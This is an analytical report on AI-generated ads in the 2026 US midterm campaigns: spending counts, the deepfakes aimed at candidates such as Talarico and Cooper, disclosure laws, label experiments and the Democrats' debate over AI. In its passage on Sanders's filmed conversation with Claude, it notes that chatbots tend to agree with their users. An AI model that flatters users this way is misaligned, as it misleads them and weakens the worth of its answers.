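The most thorough count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. The project includes an ad if a disclaimer mentions AI, if the news media or the tracking firm AdImpact have reported AI content in it, or if the project's coders suspect AI and its team confirms it. AdImpact also supplies the spending estimates. The project published its first count in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and a fuller one in September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are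 Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figures are from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

After the election, the journalism institute Poynter reported a total of $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). This total appears to update the same count.

| Date (2026) | Ads found | Spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
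|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million | 90% | Not given | Not given |

The remaining ads came from independent candidates and from groups with no clear party. Nearly half of the ads in the October count showed AI-generated versions of real politicians, according to Raw Story.

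These are minimum figures. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said in May that its count catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. An AI-generated crowd behind a candidate, or an AI voice reading the script, could easily escape notice. Such uses are probably common, since 83 percent of political professionals surveyed by the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) said they use AI for work at least weekly. The count covers advertising on television, streaming services and digital platforms, so it may also leave out clips that campaigns post online for free.

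The fall in the disclosure rate may partly reflect how the ads were counted. In May the project's coders had just started, so the first count relied heavily on news reports and on searches for disclaimers, which tend to find labelled ads. As the coders worked through more of the year's advertising, they would have found more unlabelled ads even if campaigns' habits had not changed. But the spending data suggest that labelled ads also had smaller budgets. In September, 69 percent of the ads had no disclaimer, and these accounted for 78 percent of the money. That comes to an average of about $550,000 for each unlabelled ad and $350,000 for each labelled one.

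The reported Republican share may have risen from 81 to 90 percent because the final figure leaves out nonpartisan ads. Without those ads, the share was already 87 percent in October. It is also possible that the project added almost 200 ads to its initial 220 in the last weeks of the campaign, but all of them would have had to be Republican. Either way, Republicans ran most of the visible AI ads, partly because Democrats mostly chose to avoid them.

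AI ads were still a small part of the campaign. Total ad spending had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the $187 million spent on AI ads was under 3 percent of the total. It was under 2 percent of AdImpact's broader estimate of more than $10 billion. But spending on AI ads had grown since the 2024 elections, when the project identified less than $50,000 of it.

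Gueorguieva and colleagues ran candidates' materials through AI detectors. They classified 7.6 percent of text samples and 6.1 percent of images as AI-generated, and found that candidates almost never disclosed using AI. Challengers used more AI than incumbents, perhaps because they tend to have less money and fewer staff.

### The arguments for and against the videos

Republican strategists defend AI mainly by saying it saves money and time. Joanna Rodriguez, the NRSC's communications director, told Weigel that it can save "thousands of dollars and hours, if not days, of work" and that it makes better use of donors' money. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, said there is "no prize for running an artisanal campaign". Strategists quoted by The Express Tribune also called AI video persuasive and well suited to satire, but said campaigns must use it ethically.

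Speed is probably the bigger advantage, since being able to answer an opponent's remark the same afternoon could matter a good deal. Spending on the ads in the October count averaged about $620,000 per ad, and nearly all of it presumably paid for airtime, so saving a few thousand dollars on production hardly matters. For a clip that a campaign posts for free, production is almost the whole cost, and the savings are as large as Rodriguez claims.

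Wilson's point about prizes has also held up so far. According to PolitiFact, a November 2025 study found that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared backlash from the media and the public. But the reaction to the Schumer video was brief and minor, and Democrats eventually stopped complaining about the NRSC's videos.

In a survey by the AAPC's foundation, 95 percent of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something he never said, and 84 percent said the same of using an AI voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate. In a Marist University poll cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), 85 percent of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

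Critics have two main worries. One is that viewers will believe false things about a candidate, or dislike him because of something they know is fake. Kreps, who also ran the experiments on constituents' mail, told Axios (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026) that people may keep their negative feelings about a public figure after seeing such a video. The other worry is that voters will stop believing genuine footage. Kreps said constant vigilance is tiring and leads people to assume that content is fake until somebody proves otherwise. That assumption would benefit a politician filmed saying something disgraceful.

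Defenders of the Schumer and Talarico videos can reply that a labelled dramatization of a politician's real words does not mislead anyone. Campaigns have long had narrators read opponents' quotations in a sinister voice, and people don't generally call that forgery. If the politician said or wrote the words, and viewers know the footage is artificial, they have learned something true about him.

This defence is fair for a video that keeps to the quotation and carries a label people will notice. The Schumer video comes close, apart from the smirk. The Talarico video does not quite qualify, because it includes "So true" and makes posts from years ago look like a speech he is giving now. An ad that showed the posts on screen with their dates would have given voters the same facts. The animation adds an impression of how he would say them, which the NRSC made up.

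The defence does not cover the Cooper video, which contains no real quotes. Its makers would have to argue that it is satire nobody could take literally. That argument is plausible for the Cooper video, whose disclaimer includes a joke about tiny hands, but much less plausible for the El-Sayed ad.

Real footage can mislead too. In May, PolitiFact found that a Paxton ad about Talarico wanting "a giant welcome mat" at the border left out his full remarks. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches at Harvard, told the Times that the problem is deception rather than AI. He is right that selective editing can do as much damage as a deepfake, but it requires existing footage, which the makers of the El-Sayed ad did not need.

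### Which election rules applied

Federal law requires political ads to disclose who paid for them but not whether they use AI, and it has no general ban on deepfakes in campaigns. By October, 30 states required some form of disclosure for AI content in political ads. Most of these laws require a visible or audible label, a few also require a marker in the file's metadata, and some prohibit certain deepfakes. Many have looser rules for obvious satire, which the makers of a video like Cooper's could use as a defence. Schumer was not on the ballot in 2026, so a law that protects only candidates would not have covered him.

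State laws seem to have had little effect on how much AI campaigns use. Gueorguieva and colleagues found little or no difference in the amount of AI detected between candidates who were subject to state disclosure rules or prohibitions and those who were not. Most of these rules concern deceptive images, audio and video, and a campaign can usually write an email with a chatbot without telling anyone, so the finding does not mean that candidates were breaking the law. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest making campaigns report their spending on AI and having social media platforms share data that would help to identify its use.

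Oregon has provided an early test of enforcement. OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, reported in July that the Secretary of State's office was investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican who ran for Congress in the 5th district, broke a two-year-old disclosure law with a flurry of AI videos on social media. Lockwood had already lost his primary in May. If an illegal video had helped him win, the investigation would have come too late for his opponents. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI ad by Bruce Blakeman's Republican campaign for governor. Blakeman had posted at least 22 AI attack ads between April and October, and only a few disclosed the use of AI.

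Rep. Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, has proposed a bill that would let candidates sue for damages if their opponents run "materially deceptive" AI ads. She told Weigel that she did not have "a huge problem" with AI ads that used her face, because "That is, in fact, me." But she objected to an AI image that showed her with Donald Trump and Kristi Noem, because "that's just never happened."

Johnson's distinction between real and invented events is sensible, but the bill might not have helped her, because the image came from a PAC that supported her primary opponent, Colin Allred, not from his campaign. Unless the bill covers party committees and outside groups as well as candidates, Cooper could not use it against the NRSC, a party committee, and campaigns could leave their most deceptive ads to their allies. Any damages would also come after the election, although the prospect of a lawsuit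 might deter some advertisers.

The AAPC is lobbying for a weaker federal law that would override the states' laws and require labels only on "deceptive" AI content. Julie Sweet, its director of advocacy, argues that disclaimers can make honest ads look untrustworthy. Her argument has some merit, since a campaign that uses AI to brighten a photograph doesn't fool anybody. But advertisers would make the first judgment about whether their own ads are deceptive, and the NRSC presumably thinks its Talarico video is honest.

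### Whether AI ads persuade and whom the labels hurt

There is still very little experimental evidence on ads like these. In the best experiment on labels, by Gallegos and colleagues, labelled policy messages persuaded people as well as unlabelled ones. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and about 95 percent of the people who saw a label naming the author as an AI or a human expert believed the label. If attack ads work the same way, a label would tell viewers that an ad was AI-generated but would not reduce the harm to the candidate it attacks.

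Learning that content is AI-generated may affect policy arguments and video footage differently. The quality of a policy argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, so readers have no strong reason to discount one from a chatbot. Footage is supposed to be evidence that something happened, so viewers who learn that it is artificial should discount it completely. The most important question about the Cooper video is whether viewers do this, and an experiment on policy messages cannot answer it.

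Labelling an ad as AI-generated may hurt its sponsor more than its target. The AAPC (2024) reports that in a 2024 experiment at New York University, people found labelled ads less trustworthy and became more sceptical of the candidate behind them. The AAPC lobbies against broad labelling rules and did not give the size of the effect. However, the result fits with other experiments, in which people thought less of a message's sender after learning that the message came from AI.

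Together, these results suggest that a labelled attack could still damage its target, though its sponsor loses some trust. That loss is a real deterrent for a candidate like Paxton, who needs people to vote for him. It deters the NRSC or a PAC few voters recognise less, because neither appears on the ballot. This may be one reason to expect the most extreme videos from committees and outside groups.

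A better experiment would take one real quotation, such as Talarico's post, and show it to randomly chosen voters in three forms: as text with its date, as a labelled AI video and as an unlabelled one. A week later, researchers would ask the voters what Talarico had said, when he said it and what they thought of him and the sponsor. Comparing their answers would show what effect the animation has beyond that of the text, and how much of that effect a label removes. The experiment would be simple and inexpensive to run, and the NRSC has already made the video.

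### What the November results can tell us

Talarico won his Senate race despite being one of the year's most deepfaked candidates. Republicans suffered heavy losses up and down the ballot. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI and have much left to try.

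The results do not fully support the first half of that headline. Talarico might have won by more without the videos, or they might have made no difference. AI was also only one part of the advertising against him. In the two weeks to 11 October, advertisers spent $96 million on the Texas race, 73 percent of it on the Republican side, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Nobody could separate the effect of a few deepfakes from that of the other advertising, let alone from that of voters' opinions of Paxton. The results do show that a candidate can win despite being a favourite target of deepfakes, contrary to the strongest fear about them.

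Future AI ads may be harder to study. *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) reported that the data AI companies gathered during these campaigns will help them aim ads at very specific audiences. The Wesleyan count depends on journalists and coders noticing an ad. If a campaign made a different video of its opponent for each of 500 small groups of voters, journalists, researchers and the opponent might never see most of them.

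## Democrats divided over using AI-generated content

Democratic campaigns and groups ran only about one in eight of the AI-generated ads researchers had counted by mid-October 2026. Democrats had been arguing since the spring about whether this restraint was wise. Several senators and a well-known ad maker wanted Democrats to use AI more in their messaging, while others feared the party would lose jobs, activists and votes if it did.

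### The push in April

Sen. Cory Booker of New Jersey leads Senate Democrats' online work and has coached his colleagues on social media. In April he told NOTUS that leaving AI out of a larger communication strategy "would be malpractice". He said he did not want his party to be "caught flat-footed" and would keep pushing his colleagues to use AI constructively to explain their policies. He did not say which uses he had in mind. They could range from asking a chatbot to shorten a speech for Instagram to making a fake video of an opponent, which carry very different risks.

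Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, who chairs the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee (DSCC), said that AI can make "some pretty good, funny ads", but that candidates decide how to present their own campaigns. Leaving the decision to them avoids a fight within the party, but it gives the DSCC little basis for objecting if one candidate releases a deepfake that embarrasses the others.

Sen. Mark Kelly of Arizona downloaded Claude partly because Republicans were relying on AI, and he has used it to try to build his own apps. He wanted to understand what it could do, and he regretted that Democrats had fallen behind on social media and podcasts in past campaigns. Democrats could accept his argument for learning about AI without making anything with it.

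Julian Mulvey, whose firm makes content for the left-wing politicians Zohran Mamdani and Graham Platner, made the clearest call for AI ads. "Democrats should be using AI in ad-making," he told Weigel, because it offers too many opportunities for visual storytelling to ignore. He also approved of California's rules, which he said require rigorous disclaimers and stop campaigns from putting words in opponents' mouths. He may have overestimated those rules, since a federal judge had voided one of the state's deepfake laws, as Karayanis (2025) noted in an opinion piece. Campaigns could still follow the limits Mulvey described voluntarily.

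Rep. Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the top Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, was more guarded in August. Speaking about the work of Congress rather than ads, he told The Washington Post, "We want to make sure we're using AI, and AI isn't using us." The same week, a Democratic and a Republican strategist discussed when AI ads become risky, particularly when they include an AI-generated likeness of a candidate, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Election Briefing* (2026).

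### Why others resist

Many Democrats worry about people losing work to AI. Weigel found dread in the party about job losses among visual artists and camera crews. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Democratic operatives were also worried about privacy and their own jobs. The worry about jobs is reasonable, since much of the money the NRSC says it saves with AI would presumably have paid editors and crews.

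Activists' dislike of "slop" is another obstacle. Weigel judged that AI imagery causes a backlash among progressives but not among conservatives. Yet a June 2025 Pew poll found nearly identical concern about AI among Democrats and Republicans, as Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders noted in *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Schneier on Security, 2025). Both could be true if the partisan difference is mainly among activists. Campaigns still have reason to care what activists think, because activists donate, knock on doors and share campaign videos.

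Candidates who criticise AI companies also risk looking like hypocrites. Weigel thought that a candidate who had expressed any scepticism about data centres or concern about AI's threat to workers would suffer politically even for cleaning up a photo with AI. That seems too strict. Someone who wants safety rules for AI can use it without contradiction, much as a driver can support speed limits. The charge of hypocrisy is harder to answer for a candidate who wants to stop data centre construction and uses AI to make an ad about it.

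Some Democrats expected AI ads to backfire with voters. The Washington Post article *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) quoted several strategists who thought authenticity and the cost of living mattered more to voters than any advantage from synthetic video. Karthik Ganapathy, who co-founded a Democratic group that wants guardrails on AI, said many Americans see themselves as "on the losing side" of the technology. Valentina Perez, the Democratic strategist in the August discussion, said her firm asks clients to consider whether obvious AI use would undercut an ad's message.

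### What the Democratic National Committee allows

The Democratic National Committee (DNC) limits which chatbots its staff may use. Weigel reported on 9 April that the DNC had approved only Google's Gemini for official work such as data analysis and coding. Axios reported on 14 April that it had barred ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Gemini.

Both reports appear to describe the same policy, which allows staff to use Gemini but no other chatbot. Weigel describes a slightly broader ban, which would also exclude products such as Copilot and Grok. NOTUS, citing Axios, mentioned only the ban on ChatGPT and Claude and presented it as an example of the party's caution. It left out the permission to use Gemini, which makes the policy sound more hostile to AI than it is.

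A DNC official told Axios that Gemini was chosen because it works well with the committee's existing tools, and that staff had used AI more this year under the policy. The House gave a similar reason for choosing Copilot. The DNC already had ties to Google. In 2024 it described itself as an early adopter of the company's AI, with features that analyse voter registration records, according to ABC News' *Nervous about falling behind the GOP*. In 2025 it planned to expand its use of AI to reach voters and volunteers, according to the DNC's *ICYMI* (2025).

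The policy covers DNC employees but not candidates, the DSCC or Booker's office. Neither Axios nor Weigel reported whether staff may use Gemini to make images or video, so the policy is weak evidence about the party's view of AI-generated content.

In early 2024 the DNC tried to set wider rules by asking the party's campaign committees to sign guidelines on AI. These would have committed them to check the work of AI tools, protect against bias and avoid creating misleading content, according to Merica (2024), in *Democrats want agreement on using AI*. The effort failed, according to the headline of another version of the story, Associated Press' *Democrats wanted an agreement on using artificial intelligence. It went nowhere* (2024).

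### What Democrats have made with AI

The closest thing to a common standard may be a course from the National Democratic Training Committee, which prepares Democrats to run for office. The 105-minute course teaches campaigns to use AI for research, social media posts and video, according to the committee's *AI For Progressive Campaigns*. It advises against fake videos of opponents because they undermine "democratic discourse and voter trust", Shuham reported. The course is only advisory, and its reach is limited. More than 1,000 people have taken it since the summer of 2025, while *AI 101 for Political Campaigns* argued that the committee's 30,000 future candidates needed AI training immediately.

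Some Democrats have used AI in ways that clearly follow this advice. Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, for example, consented to a deepfake of himself and used it to raise awareness of the technology.

Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, filmed a real conversation with the chatbot Claude, speaking to a phone suspended in front of his desk. Claude's answers were the only AI-generated content in the video. It was clearly a conversation with a chatbot, but viewers might give the answers too much weight. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so any agreement from Claude is weak evidence that Sanders is right.

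California's governor, Gavin Newsom, is not a member of Congress, but his social media accounts used more AI imagery than any other Democratic campaign, according to Weigel. They parody President Trump, whose own accounts have posted AI images for years. Most of Newsom's followers presumably recognise the target of the parody. However, one image appeared to show the musician Kid Rock, a Trump supporter, endorsing Newsom, and someone who didn't know Kid Rock's politics could have thought it was genuine. Karayanis noted that Newsom had signed the deepfake law that the judge later voided, so the charge of hypocrisy has some merit.

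Democratic campaigns have also used AI for visual jokes with obviously unreal scenes. A largely AI-generated video for Rep. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey shows him fighting Trump in a boxing ring, according to *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026). Rep. Jasmine Crockett of Texas posted one of herself, Trump and others as babies. An ad for Harry Dunn, a House candidate in Maryland, briefly shows AI-generated men in suits labelled "Crypto" and "AIPAC" (a pro-Israel lobby group) throwing golden basketballs at a carnival hoop.

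Crockett used AI to make a crowd look bigger in one of her ads, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). This is the most deceptive example, because crowd size suggests how much support a candidate has and viewers had no reason to doubt it. A bill in the Texas Legislature the year before would have required a disclosure on ads that substantially alter real images, The Texas Tribune reported, but it did not become law. The training course's advice about opponents would not have covered Crockett's ad, because no opponent appears to have been in it. The DNC's failed guidelines would have covered it, since they ruled out all misleading content.

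### An altered image on the Senate floor

In January 2026, Sen. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the second-ranking Senate Democrat, displayed an AI-altered image during a Senate speech. He was condemning the killing of Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse whom federal agents had shot in Minneapolis, and opposing a Department of Homeland Security funding bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Responds To The Killing Of Alex Pretti On The Senate Floor*.

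The image purported to show Pretti surrounded by officers, one of them pointing a gun at his head. Experts told AFP (2026) that somebody had used AI to alter a frame from grainy video of the shooting. The altered image had several distortions, including an agent with no head. Durbin posted a video of his speech on X on 29 January, and several users demanded an apology. His office admitted the mistake the next day. A spokesperson said that the picture had circulated widely online and that staff had not realised until afterwards that it "had been slightly edited".

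"Slightly" is an understatement for an image that includes a headless man, but there is no sign that Durbin's office made the image or meant to deceive anyone. The published parts of the Senate's AI policy cover which tools may handle Senate data, so they would not have helped with a picture that staff found online. Ordinary checking would have helped. AFP reported that social media was full of genuine footage of the shooting, and the office could have used a frame from that.

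Durbin's mistake mattered because the shooting was real, and he gave anyone who wanted to doubt it a reason to. Law professor Nate Persily told Axios in September that he worried more about this kind of doubt than about fakes that fool people.

### Does Booker's argument hold?

Booker did not spell out his case step by step. Put together from his remarks and Kelly's, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI is changing political communication very quickly.
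2. Republicans already use it, and Democrats will fall behind if they wait.
3. AI can help Democrats explain their policies.
4. They can use it without misleading voters or losing their trust.
5. Leaving it out of the party's communications would therefore be malpractice.

Booker is right about how fast AI is improving. Kelly Dietrich, who founded the training committee, told Shuham that the 2025 course compared AI to a very capable intern, and that a year later, "You've got a really good deputy." But this speed is also a reason not to panic, because a campaign that starts in 2028 will have better, easier tools, and much of what its rivals learned about 2026 video software will be out of date.

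The fear of falling behind relies on a comparison with social media and podcasts that is weaker than it looks, because a party needs years to build an audience or get to know popular hosts, while a campaign can subscribe to a video generator in an afternoon. Republicans might gain a more lasting advantage from their less visible tools. Axios reported that they were using Aaru, a program that creates simulated voters that campaigns can poll about candidates or use to test ads. Republicans who had used it praised its results, but their praise is not an independent test. The chief executive of Authentic, a Democratic fundraising firm, told Shuham that the firm had tried simulated donors but shelved them because they relied on stereotypes about "coastal folks and people of color".

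The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is decent evidence that AI can help argue for policies in writing, but there is much less evidence for images. FiftyPlusOne reported that Spencer Pratt, a candidate in California, became prominent partly through widely shared AI videos, many of them made by fans. But attracting attention is different from explaining a policy, and Democrats hardly ever tried to explain one in their own AI videos. The scene of Gottheimer boxing with Trump, for example, gives voters no information about Gottheimer's plans. Dunn's basketball scene comes closest, because it at least makes a point about money in politics.

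Schneier and Sanders proposed using AI to collect and organise the views of large numbers of voters, a use Booker did not mention. They thought politicians too often treated AI as just another way to broadcast. Their example was Mark Sewards, a British MP who drew scorn for releasing an AI version of himself to his constituents.

Whether Democrats can keep voters' trust depends on what they make with AI. Shuham reported that the likely voters who rejected fake videos of opponents in the AAPC foundation's survey did so whether or not the videos disclosed the use of AI. The survey did not test cartoons of Trump, which most voters would presumably object to less. Disclosing AI use also tends to hurt the sender, so the safest uses are the ones voters never notice, such as drafting and editing. Relying on unnoticed uses is awkward for a party that presents itself as the more honest one, and voters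 may be angrier if they find out later.

"Malpractice" would be a fair word for forbidding staff to use AI for routine drafting, but no Democratic leader seems to have proposed that. The charge doesn't justify AI-generated ads, because nobody has shown that they explain policy better than ordinary ads, and they risk damaging trust. Kelly's more modest point, that Democrats should understand what their opponents are using, is more convincing.

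### What the party did in the campaign

Booker's side had little visible effect on the party's ads. Shuham reported that by late October, Democrats were avoiding AI-generated ads and using the Republican ones as evidence that their opponents could not be trusted.

James Talarico went furthest. In June, his campaign had to decide how to handle the AI video of him singing in a dress. Condemning it would draw attention to it, but ignoring it might let it spread unanswered (The Bulwark, 2026). By October, he had decided to respond. In one ad, he walked through a dim warehouse full of televisions playing Republican attack ads and denied their claims one by one. The ad showed the fakes to more people, but it also gave them his response. He said he did not need AI "because the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough".

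Another Talarico ad, posted on 12 October, accused Paxton of "selling off Texas" for data centres. It carried a note saying that humans, not AI, had made it, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026). The charge of hypocrisy would have been hardest to answer if he had used AI in this ad, and avoiding it allowed him to use the issue against Paxton.

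Other Democrats had mostly stopped objecting to the NRSC's videos by April, but they also became more willing to complain. By the autumn Sen. Jon Ossoff of Georgia was calling on a Republican group to take down an AI ad that showed him getting beauty treatments. He called such ads a slippery slope "toward the destruction of truth in political debate", according to *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026). A spokesman for Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, dismissed an ad with an AI version of the governor as "cheap, dishonest AI bullshit".

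Democrats used AI heavily behind the scenes. Authentic uses it to draft fundraising emails as soon as news breaks. Around 200 campaigns used CampSight, a tool that monitors what chatbots tell voters about candidates and suggests how to improve the answers, for example by publishing full policy proposals. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, the progressive group whose advocacy arm operates the tool, told Shuham that chatbots' answers were influencing how candidates "think about their stance on a policy, too". Changing a position because a chatbot described it badly seems a bigger concession to AI than using an AI-generated cartoon would be.

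In a March survey by the AAPC, 64 percent of Republican consultants and 49 percent of Democratic ones said they used AI daily. The parties differed much more in their use of AI-generated content in ads, where Republicans outnumbered Democrats by nearly seven to one.

The Democrats' bet looked good after Talarico's win and the Republicans' losses in November. But even if the AI ads persuaded nobody, they did not necessarily backfire. To test for a backlash, researchers would have to compare the Democrats Republicans deepfaked with similar candidates they left alone. That would be difficult because groups spend the most attacking strong opponents in close races.

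Republican strategists still seem willing to use AI ads after the election, judging by what they told Javaid. Axios reported in June that Democrats wanted to require campaign ads to disclose AI use if the party retook Congress. Trump could veto such a law, and his own White House posts AI-generated images. Booker will now find it harder to persuade his Democratic colleagues, who will include Talarico from January.
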